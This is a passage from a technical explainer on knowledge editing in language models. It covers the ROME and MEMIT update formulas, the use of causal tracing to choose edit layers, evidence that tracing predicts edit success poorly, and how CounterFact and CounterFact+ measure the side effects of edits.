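The rule comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), in which Bau and colleagues treated one layer of an image generator as an associative memory and inserted new pairs into it. They needed numerical optimisation because the layer was convolutional, while the matrix in an MLP block allows the exact formula above. A complete ROME edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one GPU.

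### What the covariance matrix protects

In principle, $C$ should cover every key the matrix receives as input. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys, collected at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles and not only at the names of subjects. Apart from a scale factor that cancels out of ROME's formula, $C$ is then the average of $kk^\top$ over these keys (their uncentred covariance). $C$ therefore shows which input directions are used heavily in ordinary text. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ turns it away from those directions and towards less used ones.

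A toy example with two-dimensional keys shows the effect. Suppose the stored keys are $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and the new key is $(1,1)$. An update that used $k_*$ in place of $C^{-1}k_*$ would shift the outputs for the two stored keys by 1.5 and 0.5 times the shift in the edited key's output. With ROME's update, these ratios are 0.3 and 0.9. The sum of the squared ratios falls from 2.5 to 0.9, but the second key's output shifts more than before, and almost as much as the edited key's.

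The same thing can happen in a real model, because least squares keeps the total small and gives no guarantee for any particular key. Nor can it bring the total down to zero. Summed over the keys that make up $C$, the squared change is

$$\frac{\lVert v_* - Wk_*\rVert^2}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*},$$

which is positive whenever the edit changes anything. ROME needs $C$ to be invertible, and as Gupta and colleagues explain, that requires at least 6,400 independent keys in GPT-2 XL. Those keys fill the entire input space, and no change to $W$ can leave the outputs for all of them as they were. Null-space methods respond to this by treating the least-used directions as if they were empty.

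In ROME's formula, $C$ is an explicit mechanism for preserving other facts, though it doesn't guarantee that they are preserved. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, are right about the lack of a guarantee, but they leave $C$ out of their version of the formula and write that ROME has no explicit preservation mechanism.

The protection a fact gets also depends on the text sample. Every token counts equally, so commas and common words carry far more weight than the name of a small museum, and a direction that matters mainly in computer code may look almost unused in Wikipedia articles. The objective also measures distance only at the output of one block, so two shifts of equal length count the same even if one has no effect on later layers and the other leads to a wrong answer.

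$C$ does not protect other facts about the edited subject. The constraint overrides the least-squares term at $k_*$, where the old output, $Wk_*$, may have helped the model recall the Louvre's architect as well as its city. Whether the new output still helps it recall the architect depends on the search for $v_*$, in which only the penalty on "The Louvre is a" is meant to protect the subject's other properties.

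### How MEMIT writes many facts at once

ROME's constraint has room for one new pair. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands. They dropped the constraint and added the new pairs to the sum of squared errors:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K_0 - V_0\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat W K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 ,$$

where $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old keys and values and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. Much the same algebra gives the change to the matrix:

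$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The scale of the covariance no longer cancels, so it has to be set by hand. $C_0$ is $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled text, and for GPT-J the MEMIT paper sets $\lambda$ to 15,000. The old memories together count as much as 15,000 average keys, while each new fact counts as one. Raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but made the edits less reliable, and the combined score was best at around 10,000.

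For a single fact in a single layer, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C_0^{-1}k_*)^\top}{1 + (C_0^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

This is ROME's update with an extra 1 in the denominator, so MEMIT moves the output in the same direction but stops short of $v_*$. Gupta and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 single edits in one layer and found nearly identical scores for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In Llama-2-7B, the MEMIT edits carried over to fewer rewordings (91.7% against 96.7%) but scored slightly higher on nearby subjects (82.8% against 80.8%), as one would expect from a weaker version of the same edit.

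In a batch, the new facts also share the matrix with one another. Because the key contains only the subject, an edit to the Louvre's city and an edit to its architect have the same key but different values. A matrix can return only one output for a key, so the least-squares solution gives an output near the average of the two values. CounterFact, the dataset of false facts that researchers commonly use to test both methods, rarely exposes this problem because its 21,919 facts cover 20,391 different subjects.

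Gupta and colleagues also derived EMMET, a batch method that keeps ROME's exact constraint for every new fact. It handled up to 10,000 facts and performed much like MEMIT. But EMMET has to invert a matrix of the overlaps between the new keys, and this matrix was often nearly non-invertible. They had to add a small correction, which made the method slightly approximate in practice.

### Spreading the change over several layers

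Unlike ROME, MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues had found that MLP blocks across this range contribute to recalling a fact. They also cite earlier work in which smaller weight changes made edits more robust.

For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a vector to add to the residual stream at the top layer of the range, again at the subject's last token, so that the model gives the new object. In GPT-J, it limits this vector to three quarters of the length of the existing residual stream vector. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. Layer 3 gets a sixth of the required change, layer 4 gets a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to layer 8, which gets the remainder. Each edit alters the inputs to the layers above, so MEMIT runs the model again and recomputes the keys before editing the next layer.

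Because MEMIT spreads the change across six matrices, each has to supply only part of it, and later layers can make up for what earlier ones missed. But every text the model processes then passes through six altered matrices. In the MEMIT paper's tests, editing more layers improved specificity as well as efficacy and generalisation, so making each change smaller seems to have outweighed altering more matrices. Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit of spreading an edit depends on the model and the batch size. Editing a single layer with MEMIT was enough for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, and spreading the edit helped with larger batches. In Llama-2-7B, a single layer was enough for only 256 facts, and spreading the edit did not improve results for larger batches.

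### Editors that build on ROME and MEMIT

ROME dates from 2022, and MEMIT was presented at a conference in 2023. Many editing methods from 2025 and 2026 still use their keys, values and least-squares updates. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) builds on both, and on PMET, which spreads edits as MEMIT does but optimises the value slightly differently. AlphaEdit, the method that Suresh and Hariharan reproduced, keeps the key–value formulation but restricts the directions of the update. Its advantage carried over unevenly to newer models such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to assumptions about model architecture that AlphaEdit inherits from its predecessors.

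Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied MEMIT to models that generate text by filling in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Attention in these models runs in both directions, so the key at the subject can depend on the text after it. The best place to edit was still the early and middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token, as in left-to-right models. Edits worked when the new object was a single token but became much less reliable as the object got longer. Park and Jo traced the failure to the search for the value, which had scored the object only with all of its tokens masked, even though generation also includes steps where some of them are already filled in. Including these partly filled states in the search recovered most of the lost performance.

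## Why locating a fact does not show which layer to edit

An editor can apply ROME's formula to any layer and so has to choose one. Meng and colleagues looked for the layer where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, assuming it would also be the best place to change them, and chose layer 18. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on individual facts and found that knowing where a fact seemed to be stored was almost useless for predicting where an edit would work.

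### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. Meng and colleagues illustrate it with "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of such vectors. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
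3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ its probability after the experimenter restores the vector $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

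$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

Hase and colleagues report that, for a similar prompt, GPT-J assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.5, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.499.

A large indirect effect shows that the restored vector carries enough information about the subject for the later layers to find the answer. It doesn't show which weights put that information there, because a vector in the residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. A single block contributes so little that restoring it alone has hardly any effect, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. A result for "layer 15" of the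 MLP blocks is therefore a result for a group of layers centred on layer 15.

The number of layers restored at once affects where a fact seems to be. A window of ten layers gets cut off near the bottom of the model, so the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This favours layer 5. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows, many of the peaks near layer 5 moved down towards layer 1, and a similar cluster of peaks near the top moved up towards the last layer.

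### From average traces to the middle layers

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, mostly through attention, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

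To isolate the role of the MLP blocks, the researchers also restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model answer, while restoring one in higher layers helped almost as much as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this difference between layers. The middle MLP blocks therefore seem to perform a computation that the model needs to answer.

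From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well. To check this, they made ROME edits at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, which was within the range they had identified by tracing.

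This evidence shows that, averaged over many facts, layers with large tracing effects are also layers where edits tend to generalise. It does not show whether an editor should change a particular fact at layer 20 if the trace for that fact peaks there. If any middle block can store any fact, there may be no reason to prefer layer 20.

Tracing the same fact can also point to different layers depending on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL using three wordings. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" pointed to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and a sentence calling the tower the most iconic structure in the city to layer 20. These are a few hand-picked prompts, but they show the difficulty of choosing one layer for an edit that should cover every wording.

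Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where holding the MLP outputs fixed changes the traces most relative to holding attention fixed. *Moir* (2026) edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest combined indirect effect in each model. In Qwen3, the peak indirect effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so this method could choose different layers for the two versions.

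### Tracing and edit success for individual facts

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these facts, the trace peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J. Some traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. ROME still changed these facts successfully at its usual layer.

To measure this, the researchers used ROME to write a false object for each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false object, as a share of the largest possible rise:

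$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}.$$

If the false object starts at a probability of 0.2 and ends at 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. They also expressed the tracing effect as a fraction, the indirect effect divided by the total effect. They restored five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token.

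The strength of a fact's trace at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with the rewrite score for edits at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, these correlations would be positive.

Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect or both. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing to the prediction once the layer was known.

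Despite the first of these figures, the choice of layer made little difference to the rewrite score except at the last tested layer, layer 28. ROME's average score was above 96% at each of the other eight layers, so almost all the variance must come from the difference between layer 28 and the rest. An edit at layer 28 can hardly work, because ROME changes the output at the subject's last token and no later attention layer can carry that change to the end of the prompt.

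The high scores also left little for tracing to predict. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test because they varied more for reasons other than the layer edited. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and tracing explained only another 2.4 percentage points, even though most of the variance remained to be explained.

The result also held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset of factual questions called ZSRE, and with a different localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero. They also considered whether most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact. For 74 of the 652 facts, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, so an edit elsewhere should have missed the fact. Tracing added only 0.2 points for these 74 facts.

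### Editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely

Replacing a true fact with a false one is a different task from tracing, which restores the right answer after noise has hidden the subject. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original task, Error Injection, makes the model answer "Sweden". Tracing Reversal makes it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy. Fact Erasure makes the correct answer, "Spain", less likely, and Fact Amplification makes it more likely. Fact Forcing adds the noise to the subject and trains the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

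The experiments edited facts with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers that limited how far the weights could move. The table shows how much of the variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, tracing explained beyond what the layer alone explained.

| Editing task | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
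| Error Injection | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

For Fact Erasure, tracing explained at most 0.3 points. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because one would expect a fact's location to matter more for removing the fact than for overwriting it.

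Fact Forcing is the task most similar to tracing, since both involve recovering the right answer when the subject is obscured by noise. Tracing helped most on this task, but only with fine-tuning and only by about 3 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because the other tasks varied the target answer and the direction of the change without a similar improvement. Nobody needs to edit a model to recognise a subject hidden by noise, so the one task where tracing helps somewhat has little practical use.

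### Why edits work at layers where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues propose that an edit can override information that other layers supply. Every component adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change at one layer may outweigh what several earlier or later layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing may identify the layers that store the fact, but an edit can be made at any layer that could store it.

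They offer this as a hypothesis, but note that where a fact enters the residual stream should matter, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. How much it matters is unclear. Hase and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on reordering a transformer's layers as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage, while Meng and colleagues cite the same work as showing that layers can change places with little effect.

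An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea of overriding. They tracked GPT-2 XL's answer to "Elon Musk was born in" by converting the residual stream at each layer into scores for possible next words. In the original model, a word associated with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. A trace for this fact pointed to layer 7, and an edit there gave similar results. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. This is one example, but it suggests that the edit created a new route to an answer and left the old one in place.

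Work on self-repair, in which some components make up for the loss of others, also shows that models have more than one way to reach an answer. For example, when researchers disable the main attention head for a task, backup heads can take over. A component can therefore matter in normal use without being the only one able to do its job. This makes the explanation by Hase and colleagues more plausible, but only indirectly, because a backup head taking over a task is different from an MLP block being able to store a new fact.

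Later layers rarely undo a ROME edit by restoring the old answer through self-repair, as the high rewrite scores show. One likely reason is that ROME searches for its new value by running the rest of the model, so the value it finds already accounts for how the later layers respond.

Hase and colleagues limit their conclusion to short English prompts about simple facts, to two models with at most 6 billion weights, and to the localisation and editing methods they tried. They still think tracing shows where the model's vectors carry information about a fact, but not where changing the weights would best alter the answer.

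### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was stored

Researchers often reason in the other direction as well, taking a successful edit to one part of a model as evidence that this part is responsible for the behaviour they changed. Meng and colleagues used the success of ROME in this way. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strong this evidence is in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

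Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads whose classifiers do best and adds a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked much better, and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

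Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with a search for the best possible change at each set of heads. They trained a rank-one weight change, acting only through those heads, to make true answers more likely than false ones. At the selected heads, this worked about as well as the same training without that restriction. But it often worked just as well at the random heads, so the selected heads had looked special because the earlier method edited the others poorly.

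Sixteen heads might give an editor enough room to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched the unrestricted training. The classifier had not done especially well at any of these five. Because several separate heads worked equally well, success at any one of them could not show that truthfulness was located there.

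This experiment concerns a broad behaviour and attention heads, whereas ROME changes single facts through an MLP block. A model may have many more ways to become generally more truthful than to change where it says one museum is. Still, the GPT-J results support the same conclusion for facts. If ROME succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at layer 6 is no reason to think that layer 6 held the fact. A successful edit shows that a change at that place can alter the answer, but to show that the place is special, researchers would also need to show that equally well-made edits elsewhere fail.

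### What localisation can still tell an editor

Tracing did help Meng and colleagues choose the token position for their edits. It identified the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other positions. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with this, although they note that the evidence again comes from averages. In the masked-word models that Park and Jo edited, the subject's last token was also the best position, its first token worked fairly well, and positions after the subject did much worse.

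Tracing was a less precise guide to which layers to edit in these models. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in the early to middle ones, which overlapped with, but did not exactly match, the layers tracing had identified. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers for each model by trying edits and measuring the results. An average trace can suggest layers to try, but the editor still has to test which ones work best.

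Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend localisation more strongly. They argue that causal tracing measures only the effect on the final answer, so it tends to favour components that extract a fact and put it into the form the prompt requires. They instead searched for the MLP blocks that look up the fact. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the model's vectors and selected the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first found the components that extract the answer, then the MLP blocks that supply those components with information.

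The researchers fine-tuned different sets of components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, keeping most of the sets the same size. Training the components chosen by tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which supports Hase and colleagues. Training the lookup blocks did better, mainly when the researchers asked about the facts in a different format. After edits to individual athletes, the models with trained lookup blocks gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions far more often than the others did. On CounterFact, they also gave the new answer slightly less often for similar but unrelated subjects.

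The lookup edits were also harder to reverse. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the components chosen by tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, while models edited at the lookup blocks recovered only about 20%. Classifiers could also still identify the old sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited with tracing. The tracing-based edits had changed the answer but left much of the old information in place, which a rewrite score would not show.

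These results are good evidence that the kind of localisation matters. They don't quite contradict Hase and colleagues, because Guo and colleagues looked for one set of blocks for a whole group of facts and did not try to predict the best layer for each. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned on batches of facts and included other facts and ordinary text in the training to protect them, so the advantage may not carry over to a single ROME edit. When they edited facts about every athlete in a sport at once, most choices of components performed about equally well.

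In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) stop searching for each fact's location. They first tried every layer for every fact, using a variant of ROME in GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A single fixed layer usually worked almost as well as the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 98.7%, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the corresponding scores in GPT-2 XL were 82.6% and 89.0%. On most datasets, choosing a different layer for each fact could therefore improve results only slightly, even with a perfect localisation method.

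To find a good fixed layer without trying them all, Datta and colleagues compare two gradients. For each layer $L$ they compute

$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i}^\top\, g'_{L,i},$$

where $g_{L,i}$ is the gradient of the model's error on the old answer to question $i$ with respect to the layer's weights, and $g'_{L,i}$ is the gradient for the new answer. The score is high when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. For a single question, the smallest weight change that lowers the error on the new answer by $\delta$ has length of about $\delta/\lVert g'_L\rVert$. Since $\phi_L$ cannot exceed $\lVert g_L\rVert\,\lVert g'_L\rVert$, this length is at most

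$$\frac{\delta\, G}{\phi_L},$$

where $G$ is the largest value of $\lVert g_L\rVert$ in any layer. A high score therefore guarantees that a fairly small change is enough. It doesn't guarantee few side effects, because these also depend on which inputs the change responds to.

In GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way improved the overall editing score by an average of 1.94% over layers chosen by tracing. The small gain suggests that tracing already finds a reasonable region when researchers average its results over many facts. On ZSRE, layers chosen by tracing also scored higher than the average of three random layers in all three models, by 2.4 to 6 points out of 100. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, because tracing can help researchers avoid a poor layer when they choose one for the whole model, even if it can't identify the best layer for one fact.

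### Choosing a layer with side effects in mind

Most of these results concern whether the edited model gives the new answer. In an appendix, Hase and colleagues ask whether tracing predicts the effect on similar subjects. Their neighbourhood score uses prompts in which another subject has the same true object. For example, if the edit changes the country of Paris, a prompt might ask about Marseille. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the false object before and after the edit, the score is

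$$1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}.$$

The score for sparing similar subjects equals 1 if the edit leaves the probability unchanged and 0 if the probability changes as much as it can. For ordinary ROME edits, the layer explained only 1.1% of the variance in this score, so most of the variation must come from differences between facts. Tracing results explained another 0.5 percentage points, and they never added more than 2 points for any editing task or method. A trace therefore doesn't help an editor find a layer where an edit will spare similar subjects.

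The choice of layer did affect how much the model retained of its other knowledge about the edited subject. Hase and colleagues had the original model write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much less probability the edited model assigned to the same text. By this measure, edits in later layers generally did less harm than edits in earlier ones, roughly the reverse of the pattern for edit success. This may be partly because edits in later layers have less effect of any kind.

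Datta and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL show an extreme case of the same problem. On all five datasets, the best fixed layer for producing the new answer was between 15 and 19, counting from zero, while the best for leaving unrelated answers unchanged (specificity) was 47, the last layer. An edit there at the subject's last token usually can't reach the end of the prompt. A layer can therefore score almost perfectly on specificity simply because edits to it do nothing.

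The same trade-off affects layers where editing works. In Gemma-3-12B, editing the layer chosen by gradients instead of the one chosen by tracing raised accuracy on the edited ZSRE questions from 85.8% to 95.4%, and on rewordings from 70.4% to 88.0%. But the share of the model's output that stayed the same on unrelated questions fell from 94.2% to 77.4%. The overall score still rose because it averages these measures, so gains on the edited fact can offset changes to unrelated answers.

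## What specificity tests detect and what they miss

Researchers use specificity scores to choose layers and to compare editing methods. The most common score comes from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. It is good at detecting one side effect, the spread of the new answer to similar subjects. It misses errors like the one about Obama's birthplace, and it doesn't measure changes to any word other than the old and new objects.

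### How CounterFact scores specificity

A typical CounterFact record contains a false fact, two rewordings of the edit prompt, ten neighbourhood prompts and three openings for longer texts. Meng and colleagues chose false facts to which models assign low probability. Earlier benchmarks often tested edits towards answers that already had a fairly high probability, which made editing look easier than it is.

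A neighbourhood prompt concerns a different subject with the same relation and the same original object. Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Montesquieu's native language was also French, so "The native language of Montesquieu is" can serve as a neighbourhood prompt. With $P^*$ for the edited model's probabilities, the edit passes on this prompt if

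$$P^*(\text{French}) > P^*(\text{English}).$$

The neighbourhood score is the share of such prompts that the edited model passes. Meng and colleagues used similar subjects because an edit is most likely to spill over to them. The older ZSRE benchmark pairs each edit with one unrelated fact drawn from a very wide range. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on these facts both before and after ROME edits. Even unconstrained fine-tuning, which did great damage on CounterFact, lowered the ZSRE score only to 23.2%.

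On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL passed 75.4% of neighbourhood prompts after ROME edits, compared with 78.1% before editing. The unedited score is the natural baseline, because GPT-2 XL gets many of these facts wrong without any edit. ROME therefore lowered the score by only 2.7 points, and its edits carried over to 96.4% of rewordings. Meng and colleagues also tested KE and MEND, two editors that train a separate network to predict the weight changes. ROME looked almost perfectly specific next to the versions trained on CounterFact, which did about as well on rewordings but passed only 6.9% and 5.5% of neighbourhood prompts.

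But this comparison is easy to pass. If the probability of "French" after the Montesquieu prompt fell from 60% to 3% and the probability of "English" rose to 2%, the edit would pass, even though the model would probably answer with some other word.

### Adding the edited fact to the prompt

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made a harder version of the test, called CounterFact+, by placing a statement of the edit before each neighbourhood prompt. The Montesquieu prompt now follows the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", but the right answer is still French. The table shows GPT-J's neighbourhood scores on both versions, with one edit at a time. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far the weights can move.

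| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, so the added sentence must cause part of the drop. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the reason is recency bias, a tendency to repeat words that have just appeared. In the Montesquieu prompt, "English" has just completed a sentence of nearly the same form. Subtracting the unedited model's drop of 20 points leaves 26 points for ROME and 22 for MEMIT, but only 5 for constrained fine-tuning. Constrained fine-tuning looked no better than ROME on CounterFact, but it is clearly the most specific of the three on CounterFact+. However, its edits carried over to fewer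 than half of the rewordings in Meng and colleagues' tests of GPT-J.

The average probability of the old object minus that of the new one is further evidence that repetition isn't the whole explanation. In unedited GPT-J, the added sentence increased this difference from 0.07 to 0.11, even though the old object was the more probable one in fewer cases. After ROME edits, the added sentence reduced it from 0.05 to −0.12, making the new object more probable on average.

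Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, repeated the test with 1,683 facts and reported average probabilities. After a ROME edit of GPT-J, the right object had an average probability of 6.0% on ordinary neighbourhood prompts and was more probable than the new object about 80% of the time. With the edit statement in front, the right object averaged 10.5% and the new object 24.9%. If the Montesquieu prompt matched these averages, the edit would pass the ordinary test, with "French" at about 6% and "English" lower. It would fail with the sentence about Darrieux in front, because "French" would rise to about 10% but "English" to about 25%.

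Darrieux's name appears in the longer prompt but not in the ordinary one. Attention can carry the edited output from her name to the end of the longer text, as may have happened in the Obama example.

Pass rates also fall after editing in models other than GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the size of the drop varies a good deal, and neither ROME nor MEMIT is consistently worse. With the edit statement placed before Wang and colleagues' prompts, Llama 3 8B passed 64% of them unedited, 52% after ROME edits, and 31% after MEMIT edits. GPT-NeoX-20B passed 58% unedited, 9% after ROME edits, and 16% after MEMIT edits.

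CounterFact+ doesn't show whether mentioning the subject alone would cause a failure, because its added sentence contains both the edited subject and the new object. Adding a sentence with only the subject, such as "Danielle Darrieux was an actress", would test this. The Obama example suggests that the subject can be enough, at least in GPT-2-medium.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also wanted to detect changes to words such as "Vatican", which is neither the old object nor the new one. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model, $P$, and the edited model, $P^*$:

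$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

The sum covers every token $w$ in the vocabulary and is zero only if every token's probability is unchanged. If "Vatican" gains probability, other tokens must lose it, and the sum rises above zero. Both models are given the same prompt, so if the added sentence affects both equally, that effect doesn't change the result.

In GPT-J, adding the edit statement to the prompt raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The published values, around $10^{-5}$, are too small to fit the formula, because the probability shifts in the same experiment imply an average divergence of at least 0.02 for ROME. The code may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, which would leave the ratios unchanged.

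### Correct answers and unchanged answers

The neighbourhood score compares the edited model's output with a reference answer in the dataset, while KL divergence compares it with the model's output before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, call these ground-truth-based and ground-truth-free measures. They argue for the ground-truth-free kind because specificity is about what an edit changes, whether or not the model was right before.

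Their first piece of evidence is that models often don't give the reference answers, even before editing. They put 2,000 of ZSRE's specificity questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B, and another model judged that only 33% of the replies agreed with the dataset. Yet the standard ZSRE score was almost the same on the questions Llama got right (40.6%) as on those it got wrong (37.6%).

Teacher forcing makes this possible. The evaluator feeds the reference answer to the model one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token. After "Massachusetts Institute of", a model can predict "Technology" even if it has no information about where the person in the question works. CounterFact has a milder version of the problem. Llama 3's predictions matched 51% of CounterFact's reference answers, but on the remaining questions it still rated the old object as more likely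 than the new one 81.2% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the scores change when an editor protects other knowledge more or less strongly. In MEMIT, the weight $\lambda$ on old memories controls this protection. They wrote 2,000 facts into Llama 3 in one batch, with values of $\lambda$ from 150 to 1.5 million. From the strongest protection to the weakest, the average change to the outputs for other keys grew almost 3,000-fold in the first edited layer, but the neighbourhood score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. The share of prompts whose most likely next token stayed the same after editing fell more, from 95.4% to 74.1%.

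The ZSRE score rose from 38.5% before editing to between 39.4% and 43.4% afterwards, so by this measure every edited model had preserved its knowledge better than the unedited one. Yet with the weakest protection, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 29.4% of prompts.

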